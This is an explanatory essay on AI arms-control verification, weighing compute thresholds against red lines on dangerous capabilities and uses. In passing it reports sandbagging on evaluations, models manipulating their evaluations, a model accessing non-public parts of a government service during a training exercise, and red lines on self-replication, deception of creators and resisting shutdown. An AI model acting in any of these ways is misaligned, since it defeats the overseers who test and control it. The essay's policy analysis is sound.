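# Should AI agreements prohibit only what can be verified?

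## What an AI agreement can prohibit and what can be checked

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would bind states to limit how they and the companies on their territory build or use AI systems. Some things it could prohibit, such as enormous computing projects, leave traces that foreign governments can measure. Others, such as a model's ability to shut down a power grid, are much closer to what people fear, but foreign governments have great trouble checking them.

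Verification is any process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it, such as satellite photography, inspections or tips from whistleblowers. States care about it because they don't want to hold back alone. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state that does so weakens its own industry and still faces the hazards of other states' systems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so. Better verification can make cooperation easier. The study's example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles appeared late in the Cold War.

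National technical means are a state's own tools for watching another state, such as satellites and seismic stations. Cooperative verification requires help from the state being checked, such as admitting inspectors or letting them monitor its data centers. Verifying an AI agreement depends heavily on cooperation because a data center looks much the same from orbit whatever its chips are computing.

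### Five places to put the rule

Suppose the danger is a model that can carry out large cyberattacks with little human help, finding unknown flaws in the software of hospitals and power companies and writing code to exploit them against thousands of targets. An agreement could forbid something at any stage in the making or use of such a model. Manufacturers make specialized chips, and companies fill data centers with them. Researchers work out training methods. A developer then runs the training, a computation that can last for months and that sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The finished model has certain abilities, and somebody puts them to use.

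Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to track them. Inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and leave cameras to make sure none go missing. Alternatively, the chip can respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its response shows roughly where it is. This second method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. With either method, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for hidden data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and a hidden data center may be hard to find. Tracking can begin before a dangerous model exists. But the same chips have thousands of harmless uses, so a ban on owning them would prohibit far more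 than cyberattacks. A register of specialized chips would also miss the best consumer graphics cards, which Harack and colleagues note are nearly as capable.

The next thing an agreement can limit is the training run. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or a prohibition applies. Anyone who knows how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they will run can estimate the total before training starts. But training compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that an agreement limits because it tends to accompany the danger. Scher and Thiergart say they would ideally tie permission to a safety case,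 a reasoned argument that a given system is safe, but they use compute thresholds because AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that.

Checking a training limit is harder than counting chips. Satellites may show a data center's building and power lines, but Harack and colleagues conclude that no state can reliably see what computations a rival's data centers run, even with spies and hackers. The states therefore have to cooperate on verification. In one scheme, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data center keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and a verifier re-runs a sample of the entries in a second data center that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A cruder option, which doesn't require anyone to see code, is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors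 might allow groups of 128 chips, for instance, with fast links inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. That connection carries enough data for a finished model to read and write text, but too little for the constant exchange of updates that training across many groups requires. Scher and Thiergart still judge training limits difficult to verify, because training methods keep getting more efficient and easier to spread over many sites.

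That efficiency comes from research, so the parties to an agreement might want to restrict research too. If a better method lets a developer build the cyberattack model with a tenth of the computing, a fixed compute threshold becomes much less effective. But outsiders can observe very little of this research, because an idea can be written in a notebook and the experiments behind it may be small. Verification would have to depend mostly on interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect these to work well for many kinds of claims, including claims about how a developer works, but Harack and colleagues think that a scheme that relies on people is quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. An outsider could learn of a forbidden line of research at any time or never.

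A capability limit restricts what a model may be able to do, regardless of how its developer made it. It is the obvious rule for the cyberattack case because it forbids the ability people fear. But testing requires a model that is at least partly trained, so by the time a test finds the forbidden ability, it already exists. Testers from another country also have to be sure that they have been given the right model, that neither side can steal the other's secrets, and that the test measures what it should. Special hardware can help with the first two. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden from both. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand an attack by a determined state, and no chip can ensure that a test measures the right thing. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a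 model performs below its real ability during a test, among the open problems.

The last kind of rule is the use limit, which restricts what an AI system may be used for, whatever it is able to do. Outsiders can see how a system is used only after it is deployed, if at all. To check a use limit thoroughly, a verifier has to know about every running copy of the model, which Scher and Thiergart call difficult. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the model's weights inside a data center, and then to monitor that data center closely. Limits on cyberattacks are also hard to check because, as Harack and colleagues point out, states can build and stockpile cyberweapons in secret, and victims often cannot discover who attacked them. If a cyberattack shut down a country's hospitals, its government might still not know whether a treaty partner had broken the agreement.

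The line between testing a model and using it is also less clear than it sounds. In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during what the company described as an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A rule that covered only deployed systems would not have applied to this incident.

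### How much computing is 10^26 FLOP?

Three amounts of training compute come up repeatedly in proposals. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Scher works, sets limits at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting starting at 10^26 FLOP, which is ten thousand times the lowest of the three.

Nvidia's H200 makes a handy yardstick. It is the most advanced chip that China can buy under US license, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At its peak an H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. Real training runs get less out of a chip. At 40% of the peak, the arithmetic comes out like this:

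| Training compute | On a single chip | On a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | about 290 days | about 7 hours on 1,000 chips |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 80 years | about a month on 1,000 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 8,000 years | about a month on 100,000 chips |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, the large language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the middle figure.

A thousand chips fit in a large room. A hundred thousand need well over 100 megawatts of power, and satellites can spot a site that draws that much. This suggests that national technical means could detect a training run of 10^26 FLOP but would miss one of 10^22, which is about right for a developer with nothing to hide. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheater to spread the work over many sites, and they mention 5,000 chips as the size of a site that could take part in a large joint run. Twenty such sites could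 match one with 100,000 chips, if the training method tolerates the distance between them.

### The Oxford ratings

Harack and colleagues accounted for that last worry by making four pessimistic assumptions, so that their conclusions would hold even in unfavorable conditions. They assumed that developers can spread training over many distant data centers with little loss, so small data centers need checking as well as large ones. They also assumed that training methods improve fast, so a given amount of compute yields much more capable models than before. The last two assumptions are that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to govern even that work in detail, so the checking must not reveal the secrets.

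On those assumptions they rated five families of agreements, with two examples for the last:

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
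| Pool resources | Work toward a common international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limitations" are that a state sharing something must be able to tolerate the risk of its misuse. Most of the agreements that score well today are ones in which states share things. Prohibitions fall under "regulate", where the ratings are poor.

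The answer for data centers changes from "no" to "yes" only with a particular verification method. As a data center works, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that each identify a piece of data without revealing it. The operator later supplies the data itself to a neutral data center that both sides built and guard. Software there confirms that the data matches the strings and tests whether the computation obeyed the rules. The other state learns only the result. Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. New devices in the network equipment could also produce them, and these might take only months to design and install, whereas changing the chips would take years. Either way, inspectors have to examine the hardware and keep monitoring it.

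No state has tried any of this at scale, so the "yes" is a forecast by specialists, who say it depends on political will. If software in a neutral data center can examine a model's actual weights, it can check more than the amount of compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* collects over 20 mechanisms, with the aim of verifying rules on models, data and code. Some capability limits might then become checkable too, at least where a good test for the capability exists.

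Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful about the near term. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, because physical access can substitute for missing technology. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford study, and the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A fair amount of verification is possible now if governments let foreign inspectors into their data centers, but verification that protects their secrets requires technology that isn't ready yet.

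Limits on AI-enabled weapons are hard to verify because the weapons move around and their software is a military secret. Proving compliance would require inspections that no army wants to allow.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk about AI. Their earlier talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went poorly. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers a mismatch. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*), but it produced a standing dialogue on the risks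 and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel through which each government can tell the other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote at the time that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

That had not been cleared up by mid-November. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent did describe an agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share methods for testing models. EconoTimes also lists checks before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary mentioned none of these topics. Even on the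 American account, the two sides would compare practices without giving anything up.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), though Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United Nations also brought all 193 member states to Geneva in the summer for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But no binding treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, at any of the five points.

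One obstacle is bureaucratic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' approval yields "a channel rather than a process". Another obstacle is the wording of the promises. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked. They describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

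For the cyberattack model, the concrete claim might be that no developer has used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. Within a few years, inspectors may be able to confirm this. The broad goal is that nobody builds a model that can take down a power grid, which no inspector can currently confirm.

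## The case for prohibiting only what can be checked

An agreement could deal with this gap by leaving the broad goal out of its prohibitions and forbidding only what inspectors can confirm. The main reason is the risk of cheating. Suppose the United States and China both promise never to build a model that can take down a power grid, and neither can see what the other's laboratories are doing. If one government orders its companies to stop and the other carries on in secret, the cheater does better than it would have with no agreement, because its rival has stopped. The honest government can work this out too, so it has a reason to start its own secret project.

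This argument is usually about confidence. Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's authority against money laundering, writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that "restraint is rational only if each side has sufficient confidence" in the other's restraint. Wagman argues that Washington may give up a strategic advantage if American labs slow down and Chinese labs don't, and that Beijing "has every reason to defect" if it holds its developers back while believing that American labs are secretly advancing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for monitoring AI training, starts from the same worry. Rivals might all prefer to test their models more carefully, or to give up some dangerous kind of model entirely, but have "no way to verify whether their competitors are matching their levels of caution".

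A rule that nobody can check may also constrain some states more than others. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control in general, complains that Washington is reluctant to call out violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. That account is partisan, but differences in openness are a less partisan reason to expect the same imbalance. Outsiders have some chance of learning about a forbidden project in a country with a free press and talkative employees, but much less in a closed country. The Soviet Union, for example, joined a ban on biological weapons and secretly kept making them.

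The fear of falling behind affects governments even without a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observed in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China seemed to be backing away from stricter AI rules, as each government tried not to fall behind the other.

### The argument in numbers

Two states each decide whether to build a dangerous model or hold back. Each cell lists invented payoffs, first to State A and then to State B.

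| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both build, each gets 1, because they have spent money on a race and now live with two dangerous models. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Suppose neither A nor B can see what the other is doing. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. A does better by building in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

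Now suppose each state can see what the other is doing early enough to respond, and each announces that it will hold back as long as the other does. A state that starts to build now gets 1 instead of 4, because its rival will start building too. It gets 3 by holding back, so restraint is now each side's best choice.

Real monitoring is somewhere in between. If it catches a cheat in time with probability p, then cheating is worth 4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p. This is less than 3 whenever p is above one third, so fairly poor monitoring would be enough. But if a secret lead is worth 10 instead of 4, monitoring has to catch a cheat about 78% of the time. So if advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage, monitoring would need to be very good. The other state also has to respond to the violations it finds. If it responds to only half of them, the one-third threshold in the original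 example rises to two thirds.

Fear can ruin an agreement even when neither side wants to cheat. If the 4 becomes a 2, each state would rather nobody had a dangerous model than be the only state that had one. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B is secretly building. Holding back is worth 3 × (1 − q) to A and building is worth 2 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, so building becomes the better choice once q passes one half. A then breaks a rule that both governments wanted to keep, because it can't tell that B is keeping it.

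Monitoring doesn't help if A is far ahead and expects to get 5 from an open race, because A will build even with B watching. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the same is true of AI, since verification can't create a shared interest in restraint and a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. So the cheating argument applies only to states that would both gain from a limit if they could trust it. Whether the United States and China are in that position is a separate question.

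### Inspections reveal too much

The table makes it look as if states could solve the problem by letting each other in. They rarely do, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another state watches it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. The watching state notices an attempt with probability τ, which goes up if the first state opens itself to inspection. Let S be the total value that the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, and let G be what the cheat gains if it succeeds. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter secret cheating only if

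(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating, and the left-hand side is the most the cheater can expect to lose. The cheater loses its share of the benefits if the attempt succeeds, because a new weapon doesn't stay secret in this model, or if the attempt fails but the other party notices it. τ has to be higher when the weapon would be more decisive or quicker to make. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

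This condition alone would never prevent an agreement. The suspected state would be better off with the agreement, so it would willingly admit inspectors until τ was high enough. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would be possible no matter how strong the temptation to cheat.

But inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how few shells are in a warehouse. If they learn enough, the watching state will do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. This puts an upper limit on the level of monitoring, τ, and Coe and Vaynman call that limit the security requirement. If the lowest level of monitoring that would deter cheating is higher than the highest level that would be safe, no agreement is possible.

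Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security service that hid the weapons programs. That service also protected him, at a time when the United States was encouraging coups against him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

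How much an inspector has to see, and how many secrets are nearby, depend on what the treaty limits. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could follow its progress. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but failed to agree. An aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so any limit would have required inspectors, and Britain didn't want anyone to find out how low its military stocks had fallen.

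Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example is closer to AI. A state that wants a bomb has to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, and then turn it into a weapon. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. The weapons work is quick and small in scale, can be done on many military bases, and looks like ordinary explosives testing. A ban on production therefore needs much less intrusive inspection than a ban on weapons work, even though the finished weapon is what people fear. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

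So a negotiator should look for a large, slow step on the way to the danger, one that doesn't look too much like civilian activity and takes place away from other secrets. Coe and Vaynman say, for example, that cyberweapons are much harder to limit than warships.

The evidence for this trade-off comes from three very different periods, which together cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over the last two centuries. Officials worried about the trade-off in each period, which is good evidence that the problem is common. Because the cases were chosen, it is harder to tell how often the trade-off prevented an agreement, as opposed to a simple wish to win. The theory also predicts which limits states will accept, but an acceptable limit may do little to reduce the danger.

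### Why compute is the favored target

In 2023, Shavit proposed a three-part system for monitoring training. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of the whole training process, so that inspectors could check whether the recorded training would have produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could gather a large number of them without declaring it. The compute-accounting schemes described earlier have the same basic structure.

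The following year, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the general case for compute. They argue that it has four useful properties, and that nothing else involved in making an AI model has all of them:

| | Easy to detect | Easy to keep from others | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
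| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| The trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are the researchers' own judgments, but the reasons for them are easy to see. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A chip that one developer is using can't do another developer's work at the same time, whereas anyone who has downloaded an algorithm can copy it for free. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, then a new encryption algorithm. Chips also have a known speed, so inspectors can add up their computing power, but nobody has a comparable way to measure research talent.

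A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the type of lithography machine needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs, the graphics processors that most AI developers use. These market shares are a few years old, and Sastry and colleagues warn that they could change.

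*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument, based on whether a resource has many other uses and how much space it takes up. Electricity generation is hard to hide, but almost everything uses electricity. Algorithms for frontier AI are quite specialized, but they fit on a memory stick. Compute is specialized enough and bulky enough that inspectors can account for it without looking into too much unrelated activity.

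The bottom row of the table above shows why these proposals concentrate on training. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and thieves can copy it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment would be inadequate without rules on development, since nobody could reliably find all the copies. Shavit adds that enforcing rules on every copy through hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which he considers unacceptable. For the cyberattack model, training may be the last step that requires a large industrial site, and the developer knows the size of the training run in advance.

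In its current form, the argument is for monitoring less, but with more ambitious methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, partly because checking small projects would intrude on ordinary computing. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to them, such as network taps or power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. For now, the researchers expect a cheat could get around the technical layers, and they don't know how well the human ones would work if the cheat's staff were loyal.

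People who propose AI agreements also widely agree on what to measure, though not on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify thresholds, and all four include one for total training compute. They would prohibit training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

Compute isn't an ideal object by Coe and Vaynman's standards, though, because it is easy to see but hard to inspect without exposing other secrets. Daley points out that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs. A monitor confirming the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

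The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes get around this. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept such inspections of its own sites. The eventual solution included a sensor at a missile plant that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The neutral data centers described earlier are meant to do the same for AI, but Daley considers it unproven that they could keep a determined state from learning more than it should.

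### Why not limit capabilities directly?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most drastic of the compute proposals. It aims to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, mostly by limiting training compute. Scher and colleagues think checking is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them.

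The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for choosing compute. Training compute correlates reasonably well with capability, especially if the agreement also slows research into better training methods. Developers can estimate it before they begin, so they are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. Outsiders can verify it by monitoring chips. Compute also tracks the resources a developer needs to train a model.

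The paper concedes, "Ideally, we would place thresholds directly on AI capabilities." But tests come after training, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain.

This argument is different from the one about cheating, and in some ways better. It would hold even if inspectors had a perfect test for the ability to take down a power grid and every government let them use it, because they could only test a model that already existed, and someone could steal its weights. A compute limit applies before there is a model to steal. Testing unfinished versions during training would help, but it would still depend on the ability appearing gradually enough for someone to notice it and stop the training.

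The institute acknowledges that its choice has weaknesses. Better data or algorithms can make a model more capable with less compute. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it do more computing when it answers a question, and researchers don't understand well how these add to its abilities. People disagree even about how to count the operations. Most importantly, nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence. The institute compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. It recommends braking hard, which means setting the threshold well below the level of today's best models, even though it doesn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It accepts that a low limit means giving up some useful AI, and that even this limit is risky.

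The institute and Wagman both go beyond what is easy to check. The institute's draft also restricts research, with interviews and whistleblowers as part of the verification. Wagman's proposed warning signs include attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, as well as unusual growth in compute. Both want the main limits to be ones that a suspicious rival could confirm, but find that such limits don't quite cover everything they are worried about.

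### Does this let convenience define the danger?

A critic would say that these proposals start with what inspectors can count and then treat it as the danger. A compute limit would forbid a huge training run for a harmless purpose but permit a small one for a terrible purpose. Shavit gives the example of computer vision models that need little compute and guide terrorists' drones. Sastry and colleagues have a similar worry about specialized military systems.

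The 2023 US executive order on AI illustrates how loosely compute and danger are connected. It set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the 10^26 it set for other models.

People who favor compute limits mostly accept this. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the concern that training compute is "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do. Shavit thinks the thresholds should ultimately depend on the resulting capabilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whether a rule achieves its purpose as a separate problem that successful verification does not solve.

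Supporters of this rule could hardly claim that being checkable is enough, because a good target for a prohibition must also be closely connected to the danger and cheap enough to give up. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1920s could have made mechanized armies easier to limit by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies might have been able to verify such a ban, but it would have been absurdly expensive.

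Supporters of prohibiting only what can be checked reply to the critic that a narrow rule that states keep protects people better than a broad rule that they break. The interwar negotiations are a fair example. Years of talks on general disarmament produced no limits on armies or air forces. The limits on large warships didn't prevent an arms race in other weapons, or the Second World War, but they did hold back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

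Coe and Vaynman defend the Iran deal in much the same way. Critics attacked it for leaving out the military bases, but a deal that included them might have been too dangerous for Iran to sign. The deal should be compared with other agreements that both sides would accept.

The reply depends on how much danger each rule would remove and how likely everyone is to keep it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a broad ban on dangerous capabilities would remove all of the danger if everyone kept it, but there is only a 10% chance that they will. A compute limit would remove only 40% of the danger, but there is an 80% chance that everyone will keep it. Then the compute limit removes 32% of the danger on average, and the broad ban removes 10%. The broad ban is a bit worse than that, because if it fails, the state that kept its word may get the 0 in the payoff table.

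The 40% is the figure to worry about. Monitoring can make states more likely to keep the rule, but it can't make compute a better guide to danger. If training methods improve until a developer can build the cyberattack model below the threshold, the 40% shrinks toward zero even if every state complies.

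## The case for prohibiting dangerous capabilities and uses

A rule that names the danger doesn't become outdated when developers need less computing power to create it. If states forbid models that can take down a power grid, a developer who builds one with a hundredth of the computing power once needed still breaks the rule. Supporters of such rules argue that governments sign an agreement to prevent a harm, so they should name that harm in the text.

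Wherever a compute limit is set, it permits small dangerous training runs and forbids large harmless ones. Lowering it stops more cyberattack models but also more weather-forecasting models, and raising it allows more of both.

Some harmful uses of AI have no useful proxy that inspectors could measure. A government could automate the decision to launch a missile with a few pages of ordinary code, and counting chips or operations would not reveal it. Mass surveillance may need only a mediocre model and access to everyone's messages. An agreement that prohibited only what inspectors can confirm would probably have to omit both uses, even if all parties wanted to ban them.

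### The red lines

The best-known proposal of this kind is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organization that oversees the chemical weapons ban. The signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which the organizers define as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviors of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

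The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines, because it wants scientists and diplomats to define them. Its organizers do give examples, including these:

| Subject | What states would prohibit | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Giving AI the authority to launch, or other critical command decisions | Use |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Deployment and use |
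| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use |
| Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts | Deployment |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Release |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Systems that help people develop them | Deployment |
| Self-replication | Systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorization | Development and deployment |
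| Shutdown | Systems that people can't immediately turn off after losing control of them | Development |

Only the bottom two rows apply before a model leaves the laboratory. A company could build the cyberattack model and keep it in its own data center without crossing the organizers' line on cyberattacks. Some of the wording would also be hard to apply. The organizers want the cyberattack line to cover agents that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, so a legal model could become illegal just because defenders slowed down.

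Scientists from China and the West had already drawn up a similar list in Beijing in 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first item in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* concerns systems that replicate or improve themselves. The list also rules out systems that seek power or deceive their creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The prohibition on deception protects the others, because a model that can deceive its creators can also hide that it has crossed another red line.

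Both groups want rules that can eventually be checked. The Global Call's signatories want "clear and verifiable red lines", and its organizers imagine an impartial body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would confirm compliance by companies and countries. Robert Trager, a co-author of the Oxford study on verification, signed the call. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed that developers demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds independent audits and research into verification. A later statement, summarized in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, calls for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and checking.

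The red-line groups disagree with people like Shavit and Scher mostly about where to start. Supporters of compute limits look for a useful rule among the things inspectors can confirm, while the red-line groups choose what to prohibit by the harm it could cause and expect the means of verification to be developed later. Governments have partly adopted the red-line approach. At a summit in Seoul, 27 governments and the European Union promised to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. But the Global Call's deadline is less than four weeks away, and the binding agreement it asked for doesn't exist.

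### What a rule can do before anyone can check it

A government needs many people to carry out a forbidden project, and a public prohibition may influence them even if foreigners can't inspect anything. The cheating argument leaves this out because it treats each state as a single player with a secret plan.

If a government joins a ban on weapons that attack people without a human decision, it has to turn the ban into instructions. Its parliament passes a law with penalties for companies. Military lawyers check new weapons against the rule, engineers add a step in which an operator approves the target, and crews train with that step. A defense minister who later wants to cheat has to undo all this, and the people who built the procedure will notice.

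It's hard to say how much of that work depends on a treaty, because governments already regulate some of these dangers without one. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, describes agreement on four of them: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, and New York gives them about 72 hours to do so. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. These rules show that domestic law can deal with capabilities directly. They also suggest that fear of the danger is enough to produce such laws, which makes a treaty seem less necessary and compliance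 somewhat more likely.

A prohibition also helps people who don't want to take part. An engineer who refuses to remove the approval step can point to the law instead of just being difficult, and so can somebody who reports the project. In early 2026, according to the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits. They had no treaty to cite, so a treaty might embolden more people. But this happened in a country where employees can publish such letters, and a government can look for another supplier if one refuses.

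Exposure of a secret project harms a government more if it had promised not to pursue one. The earlier payoffs, 3 for mutual restraint and 4 for building alone, give a rough idea of how much this deters cheating. Suppose a leak exposes the project with probability r, too late for the rival to respond, and the scandal reduces the cheat's payoff by C through lost allies, sanctions and trouble at home. Cheating is then worth 4 − r × C, which is worse than restraint once r × C is greater than 1. If the chance of a leak is 10%, C has to be more than 10, or two and a half times the payoff from building alone. A scandal seems unlikely to do that much harm. If building alone were worth only 3.2, C would only have to be more than 2. Promises without monitoring should therefore hold up better when states have little to gain by cheating, and worst for a decisive military technology.

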